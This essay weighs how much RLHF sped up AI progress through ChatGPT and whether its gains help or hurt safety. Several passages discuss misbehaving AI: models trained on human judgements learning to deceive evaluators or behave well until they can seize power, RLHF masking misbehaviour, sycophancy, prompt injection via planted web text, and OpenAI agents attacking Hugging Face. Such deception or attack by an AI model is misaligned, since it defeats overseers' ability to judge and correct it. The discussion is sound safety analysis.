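RLHF probably sped up AI development, mainly by helping to make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted to use, but nobody has measured by how much. Published guesses range from a few days to about four months, and they estimate different things. The argument for a large effect is that RLHF made language models easier to use, which made ChatGPT a success, and that this success attracted money and competitors, which led to more capable systems sooner. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the last one.

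### From RLHF to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with its InstructGPT data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The base model doesn't explain ChatGPT's sudden success, because it had finished training in early 2022. Three months after the launch, members of the team discussed their surprise in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits with leading the creation of ChatGPT, said ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks were not very different from those of earlier models. He thought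 it was better at working out what people wanted, and that people could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

That fits the earlier finding that RLHF affects which model people prefer more than it affects test scores. But RLHF wasn't the only thing that made ChatGPT easier to use. ChatGPT was also free and ran in a web browser, and Liam Fedus, another team member, said the added conversational data had made a big difference. OpenAI used some of that data for SFT. Leike admitted the team didn't know why ChatGPT had spread so quickly.

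### From ChatGPT to investment and competition

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. About 13 million people visited it each day, more than twice as many as in December. These figures came from an outside firm's web traffic data, but even if they were much too high, ChatGPT would still have had an exceptional number of users for such a new product.

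Investment and competition quickly followed ChatGPT's release. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) describes a $10 billion deal through which Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so ChatGPT doesn't explain the whole relationship. The article also reports a worldwide rush into language models by companies and investors. RLHF itself also spread. Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023) reports that by October 2023, previously sceptical companies such as Cohere were trying hard to hire engineers who could build it.

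It is harder to show that all this produced more capable systems sooner. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, so any acceleration from ChatGPT would have affected only later models. More money presumably paid for more chips and researchers, but nobody can observe the same years without ChatGPT, so estimates of the effect on progress are guesses.

### Christiano's and Habryka's estimates

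The best-known guesses about how much RLHF sped up AI development come from an exchange that began on 25 January 2023 with *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, in which Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He thought others would have developed it anyway as it became more important.

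Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. He later attributed half or more of that success to RLHF.

Christiano initially found $10 billion implausible, so Habryka explained his reasoning. He estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what companies such as Google spent internally. He thought investment might vary by about 50% from year to year, with half of that variation depending on how well products did. Events like ChatGPT could therefore account for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion was 8–20% of that.

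Christiano had objected that giving every important event this much credit would explain the total variation many times over, but he later partly defended Habryka's figure. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not the effects themselves. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes worth $10 billion each, because their variances sum to 100 × 10², which equals 100². This makes the figure possible, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT was one of those causes.

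Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was counting, he was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure. They still disagreed about how much sooner the investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Christiano estimated that 2–5% more investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, his overall estimate was one to four weeks.

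Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and his final estimate was 8–16 weeks.

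| Source | What the estimate imagines removing | How much later AGI would come |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effects on investment and competition | 8–16 weeks |

The estimates of a few days and of 8–16 weeks could both be right. The first is for the effect of removing one researcher, Christiano, while his colleagues stayed. He called it a wild guess, based on having sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was at OpenAI. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days. The other two estimates are for a product, so they also include the effects of its free website and conversational data.

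None of them directly estimates the effect of RLHF as a method. That would require multiplying ChatGPT's effect by the share due to RLHF and by the chance that no good substitute would have been ready. Suppose ChatGPT brought AGI forward by eight weeks and half of that was due to RLHF. If there was a 25% chance that no good substitute would have been ready, RLHF's expected contribution was one week. If that chance was 100%, it was four weeks. The answer depends heavily on how well OpenAI could have done without RLHF.

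### Would supervised fine-tuning have done as well?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by SFT on good dialogues. Habryka doubted this. He argued that writing enough good examples would have been much more work, and that SFT would have given OpenAI less control over details such as whether the model said controversial things. He thought this had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that the biggest problem was their far weaker underlying models.

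The closest available comparison was between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano said the comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter, who had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue.

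This comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the second model may also have had better data. And the first model had already benefited from human feedback, because its SFT examples included model outputs that reviewers had rated highly. At best, then, the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds once people have picked out good answers. In OpenAI's more controlled InstructGPT experiment, labellers clearly preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model, but we can't infer from that how many people would have used a chatbot without RLHF.

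Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. Some commenters suggested that RLHF helps more with avoiding bad answers than with producing good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely on its worst behaviour. At 13 million visits a day, one offensive answer per 10,000 visits would mean 1,300 a day, while one per million would mean 13. A company worried about its reputation would care about that difference, even though it would hardly change an ordinary benchmark score.

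Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it soon became known for aggressive replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Relying on that guess, Habryka argued that RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one, and that Microsoft would need it to fix the chatbot. Someone else in the thread thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Bing's chatbot also read search results, so users could try to steer it by planting text on the web.

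Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot had run on an early version of GPT-4, so it differed from ChatGPT in its base model as well. Microsoft had responded to the early problems by limiting conversations to five exchanges, a crude fix that needed no retraining but made the product less useful. Neither fact shows how Microsoft trained the model. Even if Gwern's guess was right, one poorly behaved chatbot is weak evidence about how well SFT could have worked.

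Substitutes for RLHF appeared soon afterwards. Anthropic published Constitutional AI, its method of training on AI feedback, in December 2022, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) followed in May 2023. Both methods built on RLHF, so their early arrival doesn't show that the field would have managed without it. DPO is derived from the RLHF objective and still needs preference data. Constitutional AI relied on a model trained with something like RLHF, according to Interconnects. Without RLHF, these methods might have come later or in another form.

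LIMA, the model that Meta's researchers trained on 1,000 example answers, is better evidence for Christiano's view. Its training used no reinforcement learning, yet judges usually found its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's. But the two had different base models, and LIMA was never exposed to millions of users, some of them trying to make it misbehave.

SFT could probably have produced a chatbot good enough to impress people, but it's less clear that OpenAI would have been willing to release it to the public in 2022.

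### Would somebody else have developed RLHF?

Christiano says he never doubted that RLHF would happen sooner or later. He thinks his team worked on it before it mattered commercially, and that Schulman's team would have produced it, or something equally good, without him. Habryka didn't find this reassuring, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety too and might have been persuaded not to do it. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's. The only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

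DeepMind is a partial counterexample. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, but one of Sparrow's senior researchers was Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models on human feedback. The basic idea depended less on a few people, since two groups had independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. It still took six years for anyone to make it work with deep neural networks on a practical number of human labels.

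*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), published by the AI safety company Conjecture three weeks after Christiano's post, argues that seemingly obvious ideas can go unused for a long time. Few researchers worked at the frontier, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became widely known and AI companies began training models to do it. This is a good reason to doubt that someone else would have developed RLHF immediately, but it doesn't show how long the delay would have been.

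The company also argues that a small early advance has large consequences because progress is exponential. That conclusion needs a further assumption. If capability grows in proportion to e^(gt), where t is time and g is the growth rate, then shifting the whole curve a week earlier makes every later level of capability arrive exactly a week earlier. The lead stays at one week even as the difference in capability grows.

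The delay grows only if the early advance raises the growth rate g, perhaps by attracting investment that pays for more progress. If AGI would otherwise be ten years away, a permanent 1% increase in g would bring it forward by about five weeks. An increase that lasted only one year would bring it forward by about four days. The case for a large acceleration therefore depends on ChatGPT having changed investment and competition for many years, not just on RLHF having arrived early.

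### An earlier route, through larger models

RLHF may also have sped up AI development before ChatGPT, by giving safety researchers a reason to build bigger models. In *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's recording of a conversation among its founders, Dario Amodei said of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI that the whole reason for scaling up was that existing models weren't smart enough for RLHF. His cofounder Chris Olah said the safety team also wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take them and their concerns seriously.

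Christiano's recollections fit this account. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford tried RLHF on an older type of language model, but the results weren't promising enough to continue. He had also expected more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers, to start working with models about 100 times smaller than the methods turned out to need.

This route could matter more than ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Christiano, too, thinks the main argument that safety researchers did harm concerns their part in training language models, not RLHF. But RLHF was not responsible for everything that followed from GPT-3, because other people had the main techniques and ordinary reasons to scale them up. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design these models use,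 and Radford introduced the pretraining method at OpenAI. Christiano says neither development had anything to do with alignment.

### What reasoning models owe to RLHF

Since 2024, much of AI's progress in mathematics and coding has come from reasoning models, which developers train using large amounts of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If RLHF made RLVR possible much sooner, RLHF's total effect on AI development would be larger than its effect through ChatGPT.

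The methods of RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) overlap. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective and replaced the reward model with a program that checks answers. Many RLVR projects use GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as a variant of PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In his course slides, Lambert presents RLVR as part of the same post-training process as instruction tuning and RLHF. Some engineering experience probably carried over too. Christiano recalls that Irving's team had to build significant infrastructure for working with language models at scale before it could finish its first RLHF project in 2019.

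Some people also worked on both ChatGPT and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI thanks Jakub Pachocki, Jerry Tworek and Lukasz Kaiser in its launch post for ChatGPT, and lists all three among the leaders in its credits for o1. But the ChatGPT post names more than 80 people without explaining what each of them did. The overlap shows that the projects shared staff, but not that these three learned how to build o1 by working on RLHF.

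There are also good reasons to think RLVR would have arrived without RLHF. Schulman and his colleagues developed PPO in 2017 for reinforcement learning in general, testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. A checked answer is also a simpler reward than a learned model of human preferences, because it needs no labellers. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained with RLVR directly from a base model, so a model doesn't need RLHF before RLVR. RLVR does need a base model that sometimes gets the answer right, but that ability comes from pretraining.

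RLHF therefore probably saved some engineering work and gave a group of researchers early practice in applying reinforcement learning to language models. The first reasoning models may have arrived sooner as a result, but the accounts of the people involved are not enough to estimate by how many weeks or months.

Reinforcement learning has since become so central that companies now treat pausing it as a serious safety measure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The pause concerned reinforcement learning in general, so it does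 not show how much OpenAI's current models depend on human feedback.

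## Do the capability gains count for or against RLHF as safety work?

The gains count in RLHF's favour where they help people supervise models that would exist anyway, and against it where they speed up the development of dangerous models. Most of the argument over which effect is larger dates from the months after ChatGPT's release, when safety researchers who had worked on RLHF had to answer colleagues who thought that work had made things worse. The two sides were often asking different questions.

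### Several questions in one

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to separate these questions. One is whether a company could safely build AGI by training it on the judgements of unaided people. He thought this would probably go badly. People sometimes can't tell whether an action is good, and when they get it wrong, training rewards the system for deceiving them. Even perfect judges would give good scores to a system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power.

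Whether RLHF will be part of a plan that works is a different question. Shlegeris thought it very likely would be, if RLHF means any training on an overseer's evaluations. The overseers could have AI assistants, and a red team (people who look for inputs that make a model misbehave) could supply some of the training prompts. But he compared RLHF to backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to adjust a network's parameters. Nearly every plan will use backpropagation, but nobody would call it an alignment plan. A commenter replied that few people dispute either of these answers. People do dispute whether safety schemes built on RLHF are promising research, and Shlegeris had given few reasons to think they are.

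He also thought that the first RLHF papers had some value, that RLHF had quite plausibly sped up AGI, and that he wouldn't normally recommend more work on making RLHF efficient. These opinions are all compatible, so the question of whether RLHF is good for safety has no single answer.

### Arguments that the gains help

Ouyang and colleagues' point about the alignment tax leads to an argument about adoption:

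1. Developers are more likely to use a safety method if it costs them little performance.
2. RLHF costs little and often makes a model more useful.
3. So developers will use it, and its safety benefits will reach the public.

The evidence for the premises is good. Reinforcement learning added little to InstructGPT's training compute, labellers much preferred the resulting answers, and the method spread quickly. The conclusion is weaker, because developers can use RLHF to make a model helpful without also training it to be harmless. Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward models tended to favour harmful answers, and using users' ratings as a reward helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Commercial demand leads developers to adopt RLHF, but it also influences what they reward.

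Shlegeris offers a different argument, which starts from a fixed level of usefulness:

1. People want AI systems that are useful to a certain degree.
2. RLHF gets more use out of a given model than prompting does.
3. A less capable model is less dangerous.
4. So RLHF lets people get what they want from a safer model.

People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which supports the second premise, at least for everyday writing. But developers rarely stop at a fixed level of usefulness. OpenAI applied RLHF to its largest GPT-3 model as well as its smallest, so customers got a more useful model instead of a less capable one. The argument works better for a developer or regulator who has set a limit on capability and wants the most useful model within it.

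The third premise also depends on the kind of danger. A weaker base model probably helps if the danger is that a model secretly plans something its overseers can't detect. But when somebody uses the model for a long and harmful task, the danger depends on how reliably the model completes each step, and RLHF can raise that reliability without changing the base model.

### Is RLHF riskier than picking the best answer?

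Some critics think RLHF is less safe than other ways of getting the same usefulness. One alternative is filtering, in which an unchanged model writes many answers and a reward model picks the best. These critics argue that RLHF can break useful correlations in a model's answers that filtering keeps.

Suppose that truth and persuasiveness in a base model's answers are each normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5, and that judges can see only persuasiveness. An answer 3 standard deviations more persuasive than average will then tend to be about 1.5 standard deviations more truthful, so choosing persuasive answers also favors truthful ones. But RLHF changes the model itself, and it might strengthen only whatever produces persuasive language. The new answers would then be as persuasive as the chosen ones but no more truthful than the base model's average answer.

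The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a different result. The reward depends only on persuasiveness, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of equally persuasive answers by the same factor, and the relation between persuasiveness and truth stays the same. If average persuasiveness rises by 3 standard deviations, average truth rises by 1.5, as with filtering. RLHF does worse than filtering only if real training falls short of the best policy, which it may.

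The best evidence on this comes from Gao and colleagues, who ran experiments with simulated judges. When reinforcement learning and filtering reached the same score from the proxy reward model, they also had similar scores from the "gold" model that stood in for people, though reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point. Filtering also has a practical limit. In the example, only about one answer in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations more persuasive than average, so a developer would have to generate hundreds of answers for each one used.

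### RLHF as a step towards better oversight

Christiano's main defence of his early work is that it led towards methods that might succeed where RLHF fails. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Another is recursive reward modelling, where people use AI systems trained in earlier rounds to help them evaluate harder work. His argument can be put like this:

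1. People will need such help to supervise systems that do things they can't judge alone.
2. Most of these methods train a system on expensive judgements, as RLHF does.
3. Researchers learn how to make a complicated method work by first building a simple one.
4. So work on RLHF brings better oversight closer.

Christiano says that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. The robot and Atari experiments countered that objection by training with a few thousand comparisons or fewer per task. RLHF also gave researchers a baseline, which matters because it is hard to persuade anyone to work on a subtle failure while models still have obvious ones that a simpler method would fix.

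The benefit came later than Christiano had hoped. He says the most compelling argument against his work is that most follow-up research didn't work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. Safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked on small models. This argument weakens the case for developing RLHF early, but not the claim that better oversight needs something like RLHF.

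### The overhang

Christiano also argues that holding RLHF back would have caused problems later by creating an overhang, a gap between what people have seen AI systems do and what those systems could do with a little more work.

1. Base models have abilities that people don't notice until somebody brings them out.
2. Somebody will eventually do so.
3. A sudden jump in what AI can do is harder to manage than steady progress.
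4. So withholding RLHF slows progress now in exchange for faster and more abrupt progress later.

Suppose base models improve by one unit a year and RLHF adds 1.5 units. If every developer held RLHF back for two years and then adopted it, the public would see 18 months of progress arrive at once. ChatGPT's reception was a mild case of this, since developers had already been able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

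Christiano applies the same reasoning to spending. He would rather the first systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because spending can increase rapidly when it starts low. He also thinks most effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so time gained before then is worth less.

The argument depends on what delaying RLHF would postpone. If RLHF only brings out abilities the base model already has, those abilities remain there until somebody uses them. But if a successful product attracts investment that nobody would otherwise have made, a delay would do more than postpone that investment. Christiano claims only that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

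### When labels are few enough for experts

Needing fewer labels could help safety, apart from any commercial benefit. Shlegeris imagines a company that could align its model with a few thousand judgements and critiques from its best labellers. That company would be in a much better position than one that needed millions, because it could afford labellers who understood what they were judging.

The costs show why. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour to judge a difficult pair of answers:

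| Judgements needed | Cost | Time for ten full-time experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $250,000 | About 6 weeks |
| 500,000 | $25 million | 12.5 years |
| 5 million | $250 million | 125 years |

Asghari and colleagues reported a tenfold saving with simulated raters. That saving would move a project up by one row only if it started at 5 million judgements, and the project would still need 500,000, too many for a small team. The saving matters much more for a project that starts at 50,000. Ten experts would take more than a year to make that many judgements, but with a tenfold saving they could finish in about six weeks.

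Label efficiency helps when good judges are scarce, but experts still make mistakes, and it doesn't help with work that no expert can judge. It also makes RLHF cheaper for developers who only want a better product.

### Arguments that the gains do harm

The main argument against RLHF is that it leaves less time to prepare:

1. RLHF made language models into products that people wanted.
2. Those products attracted investment and competitors.
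3. This brought dangerous systems closer, so researchers will have done less safety work by the time they arrive.
4. So RLHF did harm unless it contributed more than the lost time was worth.

The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good, but the size of the effect in the third is a guess. Christiano thinks it is generally small. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capabilities, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thinks even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's efforts and so much depends on compute. Another participant in that discussion replied that safety researchers have had some of the most valuable ideas in the field, and gave RLHF as an example. RLHF may therefore be an exception, so Christiano's general estimate is weak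 evidence about its effect.

Oliver Habryka also worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading AI labs and that their involvement would make regulation harder. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and their smaller rivals can't, and that striking products might make the public want regulation sooner. These effects are hard to include in an estimate measured in weeks.

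Christiano also replied that making AI worse at doing what people want is a strange way to gain time. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

### Does RLHF hide problems?

A critic can accept everything above and still object that RLHF makes models look safer than they are. Because training rewards behaviour that looks good to the evaluator, the faults that survive are more likely to be ones the evaluator misses. People who see only good behaviour then have less reason to demand a deeper solution. Critics also argue that RLHF leaves harmful abilities in the model, where a prompt or further fine-tuning can bring them out again.

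Shlegeris agrees that superficially aligned models will mislead some researchers and policymakers. But he thinks a little RLHF is enough to make a model superficially aligned, so a boycott by safety researchers would have changed little. Christiano points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger overseer can catch. He also expected RLHF to make realistic failures easier to study, because a system has to learn from an overseer before it can learn to mislead one.

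The 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic supports both sides. RLHF on chat prompts hid their model's misbehaviour from conversational tests, but tests on agentic tasks revealed it. How much RLHF hides seems to depend largely on whether developers test a model outside the situations it trained on.

### Judging safety gained against capability gained

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors want researchers to prove that a method helps safety more than it helps capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) observe that intelligence has mixed effects, since a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. The overall effect of a method that improves both a safety measure and general capabilities is therefore uncertain. They use RLHF as an example of this side effect, which they call a capabilities externality. They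 argue that training on what people like in summaries, answers and code can make models more intelligent in general, because "users prefer smarter models".

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report a method's effect on both safety and capabilities, and prefer methods that improve the balance between the two. The most cautious researchers would avoid raising capabilities at all. Researchers could also train models on more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences about tasks. One objection is that some safety problems can be studied only in more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such systems, and that safety researchers can leave the rest of the field to develop them.

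Christiano rejects the ratio. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, and an equally expensive one produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has an infinitely better ratio, but most people would choose the second. He would instead subtract the harm from the benefit:

net value = safety gained − X × capability gained

X is the harm done by one unit of capability, measured in units of safety. The second project is better when 10 − X is greater than 1, that is, when X is less than 9. A defender of the stricter rule can accept this formula and still distrust the people who apply it, because researchers at competing companies have a strong incentive to underestimate X. A rule against raising capabilities leaves them less room to deceive themselves.

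The two sides also use "capability" differently. The stricter rule covers general abilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, but not everything that makes a product more valuable. By that standard RLHF does better than its critics might expect, since it left GPT-4's exam average almost unchanged. After SFT and RLHF without pretraining text mixed in, GPT-3 scored much higher on TruthfulQA but lower on SQuAD, so a general improvement in ability doesn't explain its gain in truthfulness. RLHF's main externality is that it makes models more useful, which attracts customers and money, and a rule that measures only accuracy would miss this effect.

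### Safetywashing

If a safety score rises whenever models get more capable, a company can train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen. It gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the single pattern that explained most of the variation in the models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer. The correlation is 100% if both sets of scores put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are reversed.

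| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

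For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two measures of human preference correlate with capability about as strongly as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are open to this kind of misuse.

So a higher win rate isn't evidence of greater safety, even when the training that produced it is called alignment. The study doesn't show that RLHF adds no safety, because it compared different models rather than the same model before and after RLHF. Larger models could score higher on TruthfulQA and RLHF could still raise the score at any given size, as it did with InstructGPT. Ren and colleagues doubt that comparing scores only within one model will protect a popular benchmark for long, since developers can ignore that convention and raise the score with a more capable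 model.

Some of the measures that don't simply improve with capability suggest drawbacks to the training of chat models. The chat models in the study were on average worse calibrated than the base models, and GPT-4 also became worse calibrated after RLHF. More capable models were more sycophantic too, but the correlation was almost the same among base models (−65.6%, where a higher score means less sycophancy), so RLHF can't fully explain it.

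### Which gain is in question?

Each of the gains that people attribute to RLHF has its own balance of benefit and harm:

| Gain | How it could help safety | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer labels | Experts can do the judging | Every developer can train more cheaply |
| Less model size or compute | A weaker model is good enough | Developers spend the savings on more or larger models |
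| Elicitation | People see what a model can already do | The model becomes reliable enough to sell or misuse |
| New abilities | Some could help with safety research | Models can do dangerous things that their base models couldn't |

Needing fewer labels is the strongest candidate for a safety gain, provided that developers spend the savings on better judgements. Needing less compute counts as one only if developers accept a limit on capability. Otherwise, a more efficient method gives them more capability for the same money.

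Elicitation is harder to classify. Habryka's argument applies to it in full, because it creates most of the commercial value. The overhang argument applies too, because the model already had the ability. Elicitation also helps with testing, since a company that tests a base model for dangerous abilities may wrongly conclude that the model has none, when a modest amount of further training would bring them out. New abilities would be the strongest reason to count the gains against RLHF, since neither the overhang argument nor the argument from a weaker model could be used to defend them. However, there is less direct evidence for new abilities in language models than for the other gains.

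### Was the early research worth the time it cost?

As a rough calculation, suppose RLHF brought dangerous systems forward by d weeks, and safety researchers lost d weeks of work at the pace they reach shortly before such systems arrive. For RLHF to have helped safety overall, the early research on it must have contributed more progress than those d weeks of work would have.

This can also be written as a speed-up. If the late stage would have lasted T weeks without RLHF, it now lasts T − d weeks, and researchers get as much done only if they work faster by a fraction g, where

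(1 + g)(T − d) = T, so g = d / (T − d)

| Weeks lost | Speed-up needed over a two-year late stage | Over a five-year late stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4% | 1.6% |
| 16 | 18% | 6.6% |

Christiano guessed about half a week for his own work. Four weeks and 16 weeks are the upper ends of his and Habryka's guesses, respectively, for ChatGPT, so they probably overstate the effect of RLHF alone. At half a week, almost any lasting contribution to safety would be enough. At 16 weeks and a two-year late stage, RLHF would have to make safety researchers about 18% more productive. That is a lot to expect from one technique, but it might be possible if most later oversight methods depend on it.

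The calculation may count the wrong weeks as lost. Christiano argues that if ChatGPT's public impact came a week early, the world lost a week like those of 2018, when few people were doing anything to reduce the risk. If such a week was worth 2% of a late-stage week, losing four of them would be equivalent to losing 8% of a late-stage week. This argument works only if safety work grows along with AI capabilities. Some preparation, such as passing laws, may take a certain number of years no matter how alarming the systems become.

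It is also wrong to credit RLHF with progress that would have happened anyway. If another team would have developed it a year later, the early research contributed only what safety researchers gained from having it a year sooner. The harm is smaller for the same reason. In a footnote added long after his original defence, Christiano wrote that people overestimate how much RLHF changes systems' behaviour compared with other training methods. If he is right, both the benefit and the damage were smaller than most of this debate assumes.

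A single value of d also hides the uncertainty. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the loss from RLHF was one week and a 10% chance that it was a year should expect a loss of about six weeks, most of it from the unlikely case. The sum also leaves out effects that aren't measured in weeks, including the good that useful AI does in the meantime, the number of companies in the race, and any warning that ChatGPT gave governments and the public.

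### Should researchers make RLHF more efficient now?

The early research on RLHF is over, but researchers can still choose whether to improve it. Shlegeris thought better label efficiency would probably help alignment and might also boost capabilities. He suggested doing such work privately, or at least not promoting it widely, and he didn't normally recommend funding it. Asghari and colleagues withheld the details needed to reproduce their method, which limits its spread but also keeps it from safety researchers elsewhere.

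Christiano was more favourable, but he rejected the idea that every improvement to RLHF is progress on alignment. He wanted each project to address a specific failure. His examples included getting correct answers where overseers can't easily judge them, making failures extremely rare when even one would be disastrous, and finding cases where a model "knows" something it isn't telling people. Getting the same chat model from fewer labels wouldn't qualify, but letting a few experts supervise difficult work might.

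By the end of 2024, some of the concern had shifted from RLHF to the use of reinforcement learning to make models more capable. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI announced o1, objects to that use but accepts fine-tuning with RLHF as long as it doesn't dramatically enhance capabilities. Early supporters of human feedback had hoped to draw AI labs away from automatic rewards, which they considered even less safe, but labs came to use such rewards more as RLVR grew. The growth of RLVR also means that a small improvement to RLHF probably speeds up AI less than it would have in 2022, when RLHF was one of the main steps in turning a base model into a product.

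### Should a developer use RLHF on a particular model?

When a developer already has a model, using RLHF to turn it into one more chatbot will hardly change when AGI arrives. The developer has to compare RLHF with other ways of making the model usable, such as SFT, prompting and filtering. For ordinary chat, the measured reductions in invented facts and harmful answers are a good reason to use RLHF, but they don't justify skipping tests of agentic work or assuming that answers are true because users approve of them.

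Continued success with RLHF shouldn't reassure a developer much either. People who expect RLHF to fail mostly expect it to fail on systems whose work humans can't judge, or on systems that can wait for an opportunity to misbehave. They predicted that it would work reasonably well on earlier systems.

A developer can also use RLHF without releasing the model. According to Christiano, Anthropic had trained an assistant very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT launched and used it for research with almost no publicity, though a public demonstration would have helped the company raise money. He thought critics should object to companies that deliberately create excitement about their products, not to safety research that makes the products better.
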